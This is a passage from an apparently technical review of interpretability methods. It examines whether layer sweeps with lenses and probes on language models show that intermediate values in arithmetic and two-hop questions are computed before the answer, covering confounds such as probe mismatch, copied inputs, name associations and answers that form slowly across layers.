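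Slobodkin and colleagues compared examples of similar length in the 12-layer version of BERT. Within every range of lengths, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than the names of people, places and organisations. But the order reversed if all the dependency examples were long and all the name examples were short. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

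Seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so the data still ruled out 96% of them. Some of the remaining 196 require extreme mixes that no ordinary dataset would have. A more realistic test gave two tasks the same mix of lengths from one of the original datasets. The gap between two tasks could still become more than 50 times larger or shrink by 86%, and some pairs swapped places. The largest change was 1.24 layers, about a tenth of the model's depth. Slobodkin and colleagues showed that the order was fragile, but they did not show that BERT has no pipeline.

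The same reversal can happen in arithmetic, with carrying and borrowing in place of length. Suppose an intermediate appears at layer 16 if its step needs no carrying and layer 20 if it does, while an answer appears at layer 15 if its step needs no borrowing and layer 19 if it does. The answer then appears earlier than the intermediate when neither step needs carrying or borrowing, and also when both do. But if 80% of the intermediates and only 20% of the answers need no carrying or borrowing, the average layer is 16.8 for the intermediate and 18.2 for the answer, so a sweep that reported only the averages would show the intermediate first.

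### Giving both values the same chance

Some of these differences are easy to remove when designing the problems. Yu drew intermediates and answers from the same range, so the order found in the Mistral model cannot come from the number of labels. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* does its arithmetic modulo 50, so every intermediate and answer lies between 0 and 49, and it reads them all with the same type of linear classifier. Neither design ensures that all steps are equally difficult. To control for difficulty, researchers would have to analyze steps with carries separately from steps without them, as Slobodkin and colleagues did with length.

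Using several kinds of probe would guard against a mismatch between probe and code. A sweep could run a regression, a classifier, a circular probe and a small neural network on the same states, with a control task for each. If all of them can read 62 at an earlier layer than the answer, the order is unlikely to depend on one kind of code. If only the regression shows that order, Sun and colleagues' results suggest that it may be poorly matched to the answer's code.

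A stronger remedy is to let the same number play both roles. In 85 − 38 + 15, the intermediate is 47 and the answer is 62, the reverse of the sticker problem. Let d(62) and d(47) be the delays that come from the numbers themselves, and let T be the part of the gap that comes from their roles. The gaps between intermediate and answer are then

24 + 38 − 15: T + d(47) − d(62)

85 − 38 + 15: T + d(62) − d(47)

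and their average is T. If 47 takes three layers longer to read than 62 and T is two layers, the sweep will show a gap of five layers in one problem and minus one in the other. Averaging the two recovers the two layers. A proper experiment would need many such pairs and would also have to balance additions and subtractions, which this pair does not.

Even T may not be purely a matter of timing, because a model could use one code for numbers it is about to write and another for numbers it only needs internally. One could check this by training a probe on numbers when they are intermediates and testing it on the same numbers when they are answers, then doing the reverse. Sun and colleagues got encouraging results in a related case, where probes they trained to detect errors in bare additions were still about 85% accurate on written solutions to word problems. But in both settings the model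 was about to write the number, so the result doesn't show that an unwritten intermediate has the same code.

If a gap survived all this, with a probe that reads both roles equally well, unequal number codes and label frequencies could not explain it. Even with the numbers swapped, though, the intermediate depends on fewer numbers from the prompt than the answer does, so a probe that can pick up traces of those numbers would have less to combine.

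## Can the prompt alone make the intermediate readable?

A sweep may find an intermediate value before the answer because the prompt supplied it, even if the model never worked it out. A name can activate a related entity whether or not the question calls for it. A probe can calculate the value from copies of the prompt's numbers. The wording can also reveal the value, for instance if the value equals a number in the text.

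### Names and their associations

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of the country Lyon is in, and a lens shows "France" at the token "Lyon". The model may have looked up the country to answer the question, but "Lyon" might activate "France" in any text.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested what a name activates when there is no question. They put names into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and read the hidden state at the name with a version of the Jacobian lens. In OLMo-3-7B, the country was among the lens's top five tokens for 71% of 24 cities. When the model wrote freely about the cities, it named the country for 96% of them. City to country was the strongest of the 14 relations compared. The lens found the right sport for 36% of athletes, but the right father for only 1% of people.

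A readable country is therefore weak evidence that the model is working on the question. If the country were readable for 95% of cities when the question requires it and for 71% when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.3. When the city's name comes before the words that set the question, the reading at the name cannot depend on the question, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, the hidden state at "Lyon" is identical in "Lyon is known for" and "Lyon lies in a country whose capital is".

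The association may belong to someone else with the same surname. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens's top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust". Rohweder and colleagues attribute these tokens to Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi.

Associations can also reach the last token, the position most sweeps examine. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found attention heads in Pythia-2.8B that copy a subject's attributes to the last token regardless of the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raised the score of "basketball". A similar head for countries could copy France to the last token of any question about Lyon. Other heads respond to the relation instead and raise the scores of many countries, mostly regardless of the subject.

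### What two-hop datasets control for

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) was an early attempt to separate the question from the name. It tested whether describing a bridge entity makes a model recall it more strongly, as measured with the logit lens. In one prompt, the model has to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", so the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. The researchers compared this prompt with ones that name another song, and ones that keep the song but replace "the singer" with a relation that points to somebody else.

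Changing the song is a weak control, since the title "Superstition" might activate Stevie Wonder by itself. Changing the relation is a better control because the title stays the same. The study found substantial evidence for the first hop, more so in larger models, and weaker evidence for the second. However, neither change rules out the possibility that the word "singer" makes singers' names more likely in general.

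In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, the same five researchers (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) then built a dataset to remove shortcuts to the answer. One type of question asks for the name of the national anthem of the country where a university is located. They kept such a question only if the university and the anthem never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They left out names that reveal the bridge entity, such as the University of Washington. They also excluded any question that a model could still answer correctly without the university's name, since the model might be guessing a common answer.

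This left 7,232 questions. Yang and colleagues scored each model only on questions where it knew both single facts. Average success was about three times as high without the precautions against shortcuts. With the precautions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered 82.6% and 84.5% of the questions with a country as the bridge entity, but only 6.7% and 5.7% of those with a year. The country figures rest on at most 166 questions, while nearly 7,000 questions had a year as the bridge entity.

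These precautions block links from the name to the answer and guesses based on the relation. They can't block the link from the name to the bridge entity, because a model needs that link to take the first step, so a sweep on these questions could still find the country by association. Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B and found that countries appeared more often than years. This may mean that a readable bridge entity helps a model answer. But a country is also an unusually strong association, so it might be more readable even when the model doesn't use it.

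### When an association is the first step

A defender of the sequential account can reply that looking up a fact is just following an association. If "Lyon" activates France and a later layer uses France to find Paris, the model has taken two steps, even if it would have activated France anyway.

A case from the training of OLMo 7B supports this reply. The model could name the anthem of the country where the Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located, although no sequence in its training data contained both the university and the anthem. The data did link the university to the Philippines, and the Philippines to the anthem, "Lupang Hinirang". The model learned to answer a question about each link before it could answer the combined question. Of 110 suitable combined questions, OLMo got 13 right at some point, and Yang and colleagues saw this order in 12 of them. An association seems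 able to serve as a first step, although in this model it seldom led to a correct answer.

Given this reply, the sequential account can still be right, but the layer sweep isn't evidence for it. If "Lyon" activates France in every context, finding France doesn't show whether the model later used it. In Merin's two-hop prompts, for example, the country was readable at the last token but had an effect only at the city's name.

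### A probe that does the adding

In arithmetic, a trained probe can do work that the model has not done. Suppose a hidden state holds 24 and 38 as magnitudes along two separate directions, u and v:

h = 24u + 38v + everything else

A linear regression only needs weights w that give 1 for u, 1 for v and 0 for the rest. The probe then adds the two numbers the model has copied, giving w · h = 24 + 38 = 62.

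Naming the exact value is no obstacle either. If a and b are the two numbers, a linear classifier can give every candidate s the score

score(s) = s(a + b) − s²/2

which is highest at s = a + b. For 24 and 38, the candidate 62 scores 1,922, while 61 and 63 both score 1,921.5.

The same method can read the answer, 47, by giving the 15 a weight of −1, but only once the 15 has reached the position that the probe reads. The table gives the R² that a regression could achieve from copies alone if the three numbers vary independently and by equal amounts.

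| Numbers copied to the position | R² for the intermediate (62) | R² for the answer (47) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 24 and 38 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 24, 38 and 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the emergence layers depend only on the layer t at which each number arrives:

E(62) = max(t₂₄, t₃₈)

E(47) = max(t₂₄, t₃₈, t₁₅)

Copies can therefore make 62 appear before 47 or at the same layer, but never after it. If 24 and 38 arrive at layer 18 and 15 arrives at layer 24, the sweep shows the same order as in the sticker example, even though the model has done no arithmetic. If every order of arrival were equally likely, 15 would arrive last in a third of cases.

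Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, probed the position just before the answer in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The numbers from the problem became readable abruptly at layer 40, with an accuracy of 0.77. Accuracy for the final answer rose from chance at that layer to 0.93 at layer 80. Patching suggested that attention brought the numbers to this position at layer 40. The probes treated the numbers as a group, so these results don't show whether some arrived later than others.

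A side result from Merin's direct-answer problems (a = k ± b, where b = d₁ ± d₂) does suggest that values arrive at different layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, Merin took the hidden state just before the answer, after layer 22 of 28, and replaced it with one from a problem with a different k and a different d₂. In 26% of pairs, the model then answered as if it had combined the new d₂ with the original k. This suggests that d₂ had reached that position by layer 22 and k had not. When d₁ differed instead of d₂, the figure was only 6%. If the state had held a finished b, the two rates should have been about equal, so it more likely held a copy of d₂.

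Information copied from the prompt is mainly a problem for trained probes and for Patchscopes, whose decoding layers could do the addition themselves. It can hardly explain the chain of values that Brauer and colleagues read from DeepSeek V3 with the logit lens.

A probe can sometimes score well using only one of the numbers. If b is 1 or 2 with equal odds, a probe that reads a and always guesses a + 1 is right half the time. In a regression, if a ranges evenly from 10 to 99, a copy of a explains more than 99.9% of the variance in a + b, although it contains no information about b. Arithmetic modulo m avoids this if b is equally likely to take each of the m values, because a alone then doesn't help predict the result.

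### Finding a copied digit

An ordinary probe had mostly missed a copied digit at the last token. To recover it, Merin turned 77 word problems into families of ten prompts that differed only in the last digit of one number. Subtracting a family's average hidden state from each prompt's hidden state removes what the ten prompts share, so the remaining differences must come from the digit.

A probe trained on these differences read the digit at the last prompt token with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models. In a fourth, Ouro-1.4B, it scored 0.92 to 0.97. Chance was 0.10, and the test problems came from templates not used in its training. An ordinary probe, which takes one prompt at a time as input, scored 0.12 to 0.27 on the same families, and at best 0.52 with far more training questions.

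The ordinary probe performs poorly because the digit changes the hidden state very little. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten versions of a question was only 5% to 7% of the spread between different questions. The minimal-pair probe has the advantage of using all ten versions of the test question, which wouldn't be available for a single new prompt. It shows that the digit is present, but not that the model can easily read it.

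Merin also added an irrelevant sentence about the benches in a nearby park. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe could read the last digit of the number of benches at the last token with 0.96 to 1.00 accuracy, and their colour with 0.99 to 1.00 accuracy, but changing that digit altered the first token of the model's answer in at most 2.6% of families. The last token evidently contains information that has almost no effect on the answer.

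An ordinary probe can find these traces more easily when the prompts vary less. On bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", the probe read the last digits of both numbers with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00, since nothing else in the prompt changed. Sweeps on equations often keep the format fixed too, so a probe for the intermediate may have nearly perfect copies of the inputs to work with.

### The copy ceiling

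The copy ceiling is the score that a probe could get from the inputs alone. To find it, Merin trains the same kind of linear probe on the digits of the inputs instead of on hidden states, with a separate on/off variable for each possible digit. If a hidden state holds only separate codes for a and b, in the form f(a) + g(b), then a linear probe cannot do better than this ceiling, however the model encodes the digits. The quantity of interest is

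excess = accuracy on the hidden state − copy ceiling

The ceiling depends heavily on what the probe predicts. For a whole sum, the scoring rule above can put it at 100%, in which case no result could count as evidence of addition. The last digit is different because it returns to 0 after 9. In bare additions, its ceiling was 10%, the same as chance. A linear probe for the last digit of 62 can therefore provide evidence of addition that a probe for 62 cannot. The ceiling does not apply to neural network probes, which could learn to do the addition themselves.

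Merin applied this test to Ouro-1.4B on problems much like the sticker problem, with answers of the form a + b − c. At the last prompt token, the excess for the last digit of a + b was −0.016, which showed no sign of the intermediate beyond what copies could explain. One token later, with the tens digit of the answer in place, the excess was about 0.21. This second result is harder to interpret because the intermediate also equals the answer plus c. A state that combines 47 with a copy of 15 could make 62 readable even if the model never computed 62 as a step toward the answer.

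Copies of the inputs don't fully explain the probe results on Kudo and colleagues' equations. When Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, the probe for the intermediate value exceeded the ceiling for copies alone by 0.14 at the last prompt token and by 0.27 just before the answer, so those hidden states also contained some combination of the inputs.

A hidden state can combine the inputs without adding them. For example, a state that contains products of the inputs can make many different functions of them readable at once. On bare additions in Ouro-1.4B, the difference a − b beat its ceiling by 0.46, while the sum that the problem asked for beat its own by 0.37. Merin therefore also swaps the operation in the problem to check whether the readable value changes with it.

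Much of an intermediate's readability can be present before a network is trained. In the base-conversion task of Darade and Thorat, a regression on the raw inputs explained 50% of the variance in one intermediate, a quotient, while a probe on the trained model's hidden states explained 96%. This improvement over the input-only baseline suggests that the model computed the quotient, but much of the quotient's readability was already there when the network's weights were random. At the layer where training helped most, it closed only 33% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one. For the final answer, it closed 89%. The intermediate may therefore appear before the answer partly because random mixing of the inputs makes the intermediate much easier to read.

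### Wording that gives the value away

An intermediate may also equal a number in the prompt. If Maya has 12 stickers, loses 6 and then buys 5, she has 6 left after the first step. A readout of 6 may instead reflect the number she lost, and this can happen with a lens as easily as with a probe. If a, b and c are random digits from 0 to 9, the intermediate a + b equals at least one of them in about 23% of problems, mostly because a or b is 0. Without zeros, the figure is about 5%. Researchers can leave out such problems, much as Yang and colleagues left out universities with giveaway names.

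Words such as "twice" or "left" are harder to control, because they are often part of the calculation. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, compared simple problems that had the same numbers but different verbs, such as "buys" and "eats". In Llama-3 8B, the operation reached the last token at around layers 13 and 14, the numbers reached it at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at layer 18. At layer 16, the hidden state may therefore encode addition, 5 and 3, but not yet 8. A flexible probe could still output 8 there, two layers before the model starts to calculate it.

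The cue does affect the answer, however. When Cheng and colleagues moved the representation of x − y into a problem that called for 5 + 3, the answer changed from 8 to 2. The model apparently converts the verb into an operation that later layers use. Most of these problems had a single operation, so the result shows that the model determines the operation before it calculates, but not that it computes one value to get the next.

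Cue words also seem to leave larger traces than numbers. When Merin replaced a digit with one of ten random words in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary probe at the last token identified the word with an accuracy of 0.24 to 0.74, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for digits. A probe may therefore detect "left" more easily than the 15 that goes with it.

Qu and Gomes found that the names and objects in a problem were no longer readable by layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B, while the operations still were. They conclude that the model discards the story at this stage. That would limit how much surface wording influences later layers, but the evidence comes from probes applied to one prompt at a time. Such probes can mostly miss a clear trace left by a word, as with Merin's colour word.

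Their interventions are stronger evidence that the model does more than react to single words. When they switched off a set of attention heads active between layers 23 and 36, the model began to fail problems it had solved before. In 91% of the failures they examined, it had read the problem correctly but applied the wrong operations or left some out. When they switched off random heads elsewhere instead, the figure was 10%. The model was writing out its reasoning in this test, so the result may not fully apply when it answers directly.

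*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) tests cue words more directly, again in written reasoning. It trains probes to recognise the kind of operation in a passage, such as arithmetic or deduction, then applies them to passages with words typical of a different operation. The probes still predicted the right operation better than chance, so they did not rely on vocabulary alone, although it may have contributed.

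None of these experiments tests whether a cue word makes an unwritten intermediate readable. Pairs of sentences that share the word "twice" and the number 12 could test this. In one sentence, Ben has 12 stickers and Maya has twice as many, so the next step needs 24. In the other, Maya asked Ben twice about his 12 stickers, and no step needs 24. If a sweep found 24 equally often in both, the words and numbers alone would be enough to make 24 readable.

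Research on how children solve word problems offers an even simpler control. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) notes that superficial shortcuts often succeed on standard problems, which take only an operation or two on the given numbers. It contrasts these with a nonsensical problem in which a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and the solver must give the captain's age. If a layer sweep of that problem found 36, it would have found the sum of the two given numbers, which no correct solution needs.

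## Does a slowly forming answer create a false gap?

A model may start to favour the answer, 47, many layers before a sweep detects it. If each layer adds only a little support for the answer, the emergence layer depends on how much support the researcher requires. An intermediate value whose support builds up faster will then seem to come first, even if a probe can read both numbers equally easily.

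### One answer, four emergence layers

Imagine a readout that gives each of 1,000 candidate numbers a score, or logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. At layer 10 all the candidates are level. From there on, the right answer, 47, gains half a point on the others at every layer, so its lead at layer ℓ is 0.5 × (ℓ − 10). Its probability is

P(47) = e^lead / (e^lead + 999)

The answer, 47, already ranks first at layer 11, although its probability is below 0.2%. The table shows the layer at which it would appear under each of four criteria, and how that compares with an intermediate value that appears at layer 15.

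| Criterion for 47 | Layer where 47 appears | Compared with 62 at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks first | 11 | 4 layers earlier |
| 10% probability | 20 | 5 layers later |
| 50% probability | 24 | 9 layers later |
| 90% probability | 29 | 14 layers later |

The model is the same in every row.

Applying one criterion to both values is fairer, but it doesn't remove the problem. A value that starts at layer s and gains g points a layer on N − 1 rivals reaches probability p at

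E = s + [ln(N − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p))] / g

rounded up to a whole layer. Say that 62 also starts at layer 10 but gains a full point per layer, and that a separate readout tracks it. It reaches 10% at layer 15, 50% at layer 17 and 90% at layer 20. The gap between 62 and 47 is then five, seven or nine layers, although both values started to form at the same layer.

In the logit lens, the intermediate value, 62, and the answer, 47, cannot both rank first at the same layer. If 62 leads the other candidates by seven points, 47 cannot rank first until layer 25. Without 62, it would have ranked first from layer 11. A strong intermediate value can therefore delay the answer's appearance even if the model doesn't use that value.

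### The right size before the right number

Part of an answer may be readable well before the whole answer. The last digit of 47 has only nine alternatives, so at the same rate of half a point per layer, it would reach 50% at layer 15, nine layers before the full number.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) observed partial answers in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model that they had fine-tuned to add two numbers of up to 260. The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of new problems right. Between layers 20 and 30, the logit lens's top prediction was seldom exact but often within 10 of the sum.

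Zhou and colleagues then looked at what each part of the model contributed to 15 + 93. Most layers raised the scores of numbers close to 108. Some also raised the scores of all numbers with the same remainder as 108 after a particular division. The MLP in layer 33, for instance, raised the scores of even numbers. The researchers describe these patterns as waves along the number line. A wave that repeats every 520 numbers has a peak too broad to separate 108 from 107. One that repeats every two numbers separates 108 from 107 but not from 106. Adding up the five strongest waves was enough to single out 108.

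Removing the slow waves from the attention outputs, or the fast waves from the MLP outputs, did not affect performance. This suggests that the MLPs mainly supply the answer's size and attention mainly supplies its remainders. In such a model, as in one where heuristic neurons each add a little evidence, the exact answer becomes readable only when enough partial answers have accumulated. A layer sweep for the exact number therefore finds the layer where that process ends.

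In GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers, Baeumel and colleagues found the approximate size of the sum around layer 28. The exact sum emerged around layers 35 to 40 for larger numbers, but as early as layer 26 when both numbers and their sum were below 100. All these problems had a single operation, so a difference of nine layers or more arose without an intermediate step. A two-step problem with a small intermediate value and a large answer could show a similar gap for the same reason.

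Researchers can allow for partial answers by accepting any number within, say, 5 of the right one, as long as they use the same tolerance for both values. The tolerance has to stay small, because with a tolerance of 15, a reading of 62 would count as 47.

### A new answer or a new format

Later layers may also change only how the hidden state represents the answer. The logit lens can then miss an answer already present in earlier layers, because it assumes that every layer uses the output layer's format.

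Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed how badly that assumption can fail. On a sample text, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often just the input token, in more than half the layers. The tuned lens corrects for the change of format with a matrix A and an offset b for each layer:

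TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

With this correction, the predictions converged smoothly towards the output, and the early layers became much more readable. The tuned lens has the opposite weakness when used to find the layer where an answer forms. It tends to skip ahead to the output, so it can place the answer too early.

The clearest case of a late format change comes from *The Shape of Addition*, which tested Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. Trained probes could read almost nothing about the current digit until layer 24 of 36, where the column sum and the finished digit became readable together. The logit lens began to read the digit only at around layer 30. A researcher who used a probe for the column sum and the logit lens for the digit would therefore find a gap of six layers, as large as the one in the sticker example, but would find no gap using probes for both.

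Llama 3 8B shows a similar delay. In *Addition in Four Movements*, a linear probe identified the sum of two numbers almost perfectly from layer 19 of 32, while the logit lens first ranked the right token top somewhere between layers 23 and 31. The probe had an easier task, since it only had to choose among ten consecutive sums, such as 500 to 509. Those sums differ only in their last digit, yet a second probe in the same study could not read last digits reliably until about layer 28, roughly nine layers later. The second probe covered all three-digit sums and had 1,000 problems to learn from, whereas the first had 400 for each sum.

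Not every answer forms slowly. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) applied the logit lens to four models on multiple-choice questions, using 100 questions from each of four datasets. On one dataset, the lens picked the right letter in a version of Qwen3-4B 26% of the time before layer 25, which is about chance for four options. From layer 25 onwards it was right 87% of the time, with no further improvement in later layers. They define the decision layer as the one where the chosen option's average rank improves most. Every model must have such a layer, so the important result is the size of the jump.

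On another dataset, changing only the option labels made the same model's accuracy rise more gradually. With options labelled A to D, accuracy was 70% after the jump and 72% at the last layer. With options labelled i to iv, it was 57% after the jump and 77% at the last layer. The slower rise presumably reflects how the model converts a choice into a less familiar label. Even the sudden jump may be partly a change of format, because the model could settle on the content of an option earlier and attach the letter to it only at layer 25.

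These delays vary with the kind of answer. In two versions of Qwen3-4B, letters became readable with the logit lens at layer 25 and digits only around layer 30. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that a model's last layer rotates the hidden state by almost 90 degrees, far more than the middle layers do, which is a more general sign of late reformatting.

### Early guesses

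A value can also rank first before the model has computed it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) uses the tuned lens to follow the top-ranked token through the layers of four models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, such as determiners and prepositions, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced around 80% of those early top-ranked tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine".

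Guesses can affect a sweep's results because some of them are right. When classifying texts as positive or negative, Pythia-6.9B on average ranked "positive" first until the last layer. A sweep that recorded the first layer where the right answer ranked first would therefore record a very early layer for positive texts and a very late one for negative texts. In arithmetic, answers that are common numbers, such as 10 or 100, could also be recorded early.

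Gupta and colleagues tested part of this pattern by replacing Pythia's hidden state partway through a multiple-choice question with one from the positive-or-negative task. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they made the swap in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they made it in a later layer. So by the middle of the network, the hidden state already determined which kind of answer the model would give. The experiment does not show when the model selected a particular letter.

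Answer length also affects the layer at which an answer appears. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a fact, a single-token answer first ranked top at around layer 15, but the first token of a longer answer did so only at around layer 25. In Llama 3 8B, the layers were about 20 and 25. If a two-hop question has a single-token bridge entity and a longer answer, the difference in length could therefore produce a gap of five to ten layers between them. The short and long answers came from different facts, so difficulty may explain some of the difference in layers.

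One protection against lucky guesses is to count a value only from the layer where it passes the threshold for good:

E_lasting(v) = min { ℓ : D(v, k) ≥ t for every k ≥ ℓ }

Gupta and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they used the last threshold crossing instead of the first. The last crossing suits the answer better than the intermediate, because under a lens the answer, 47, eventually has to replace the intermediate, 62. For the intermediate, a researcher could require that it stay above the threshold for several layers in a row.

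### Do the later layers only refine?

If most of a model's later layers only refine a prediction, a gap found there may come from that refinement. In the sticker example, the sweep found 62 at layer 18 and 47 at layer 24, both in the second half of the model's 32 layers.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, make the most detailed case that the second half of a model does little new computation. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten school maths problems from GSM8K. They ran each problem once normally and once with a layer skipped, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

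change in layer ℓ = ‖normal contribution − contribution after the skip‖ / ‖normal contribution‖

Skipping a layer in the first half changed much of what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had only a weak effect on later layers, even though second-half layers mattered just as much for the model's output. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change across all tokens and problems, so a late layer would have shown a large effect even if later layers relied on it at only one token. When they skipped layers at some tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, the second half had almost no influence.

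Logit lens results are consistent with this. From about the middle of the network, the lens's predictions moved steadily towards the model's final ones, and its top five tokens increasingly matched the model's. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network makes small, largely independent adjustments to the probabilities. The answer in the worked example builds up in the same way.

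They also looked for signs that longer calculations use deeper layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with an uninformative average, to test whether the model's output still depends on that token from that layer onward. If the model worked through an arithmetic problem in order, later numbers should matter until deeper layers than earlier ones. Instead, all the numbers mattered about equally until the middle of the network and hardly at all after that. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but replacing hidden states in the second half of the network again had little effect.

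The erasure test alone cannot rule out step-by-step computation. A model could move 24, 38 and 15 to the last token by layer 16 and then add and subtract there in sequence. Erasing the original tokens from layer 17 onwards would then do no harm. The skipping experiment is evidence against this, since a subtraction in a late layer would depend on an addition just before it, but it used a different model and only ten problems.

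Finally, Csordás and colleagues summarised each problem in a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e:

d = Σ ℓ · e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)

They compared MQuAKE questions with different numbers of hops and MATH problems of different difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. The score stayed flat in both. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, likewise found that models used about the same share of their depth on everyday language, school maths and contest maths. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use a larger share than the models they were trained from.

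The depth score measures how much a layer affects later tokens, so it misses any steps that take place within the last token of the prompt, where a direct answer forms. It also averages over many answer tokens, most of which may be easy to predict.

### Longer chains with one-word answers

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) designed a test without those problems. They wrote short family stories in which the model has to combine between 2 and 10 relations, with 100 stories for each number of relations. Every answer is a single token, so the model has to combine the relations before it writes anything. In one story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, so the model should complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter".

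Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last token of models with up to 14 billion parameters. In four of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on short chains began to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. This would be expected if longer chains needed more steps, but they may instead be harder in other ways.

In most smaller models, the accuracy curves for short and long chains began to rise at the same layer but levelled off at different heights. A fixed threshold would misrepresent these models. If accuracy levels off at 60% for short chains and 40% for long ones, a 50% threshold gives the short chains an emergence layer and the long chains none.

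Patching provided further evidence. Using up to 30 stories per setting, the researchers changed one relation in a story, then restored the original hidden state at one token and layer to see whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, information about the changed relation spread to other tokens at earlier layers. It also reached the last token earlier on average, but not in stories with more varied relations. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from pretrained models limited.

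Fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories made the pattern clearer. When training could change every weight, accuracy on longer chains rose later in the network, especially in larger models. When training could make only small adjustments to the attention layers, the models solved chains of all lengths at similar depths, although patching showed that they too spread the computation over more layers for longer chains. The models trained on every weight lost their general language ability, which suggests why ordinary models may not devote so many layers to one kind of problem.

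The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Csordás and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on mathematics, and those models did use more depth for later steps of a calculation. Models can evidently learn to carry out successive steps in successive layers, but pretrained ones seem to do so only to a limited extent. Refinement is therefore a serious rival explanation for a late gap in a sweep of a pretrained model, but a weaker one for a model trained on a narrow task.

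Curth and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped at the last layer of Phi-4-Reasoning. On ten-relation stories, the logit lens recovered the right answer from the middle layers with up to 50% accuracy, but accuracy at the last layer was 10% because the model often output a blank line of underscores instead. They suspect that the prompt lacked the model's usual chat format. Keeping only the prompts with a correct output in a layer sweep would have discarded most of the cases where the answer had formed.

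### Steps before the polishing

A defender of the sequential account can accept that the second half of a model mostly refines results. The steps might happen in the first half, in a form that neither lens can read, and the later layers would then turn the results into exact tokens. The small GPT-2 model that Yao and colleagues trained made its first two lookups by layer 3. On this view, the gap between layers 18 and 24 is not evidence for or against sequential steps.

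A model can also compute in steps while still refining each value. By layer 12, it might represent the first sum, 62, as "about 60". By layer 14, it might have used that estimate to represent the answer, 47, as "about 45". Both estimates could then sharpen over the next ten layers, with the last digits coming from elsewhere. A sweep for the exact numbers would not show when either estimate formed, although it might still show the numbers in the right order.

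This reply makes the sequential account harder to test with a sweep, because it allows the important values to be approximate and hidden. Still, support for 47 that depends on 62 cannot start before some usable version of 62 exists. The layers where the two curves begin to rise are therefore more informative than the layers where they cross 50%, provided that the same criterion is used for both. In the worked example, both values start to rise at layer 10. Comparing that layer for 47 with layer 15, where 62 reaches 10%, would wrongly suggest that 47 started first.

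### Curves, thresholds and single prompts

Averages can make a sudden change look gradual. If the probability of 47 jumps from 0% to 100% at a single layer in every prompt, but at layer 20 in some prompts and layer 29 in others, the average climbs in steps over those ten layers. In *Addition in Four Movements*, the layer where the right token first ranked top varied from 23 to 31 over 1,000 problems, with 45.4% of them at layer 30. That spread is enough to produce a gradual rise in the average. The smooth convergence that Belrose and colleagues report is also an average, taken over millions of tokens.

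The remedy is to look at individual prompts. At the layer where the average probability of 47 is 50%, it may be near 50% in every prompt, or near 0% in half of them and near 100% in the rest. Only the first case is a slowly forming answer. *The Hard Decision Layer* gives enough detail to tell the two cases apart. On one dataset, the average rank of the option that Qwen eventually chose improved from 2.42 to 1.01 at the decision layer, with a standard deviation of 0.10 afterwards, so almost every question had switched by then. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average rank improved from 2.54 to 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.81. Many questions had switched and others had not, so some of Llama's apparent refinement after that layer may be individual questions switching suddenly at later layers.

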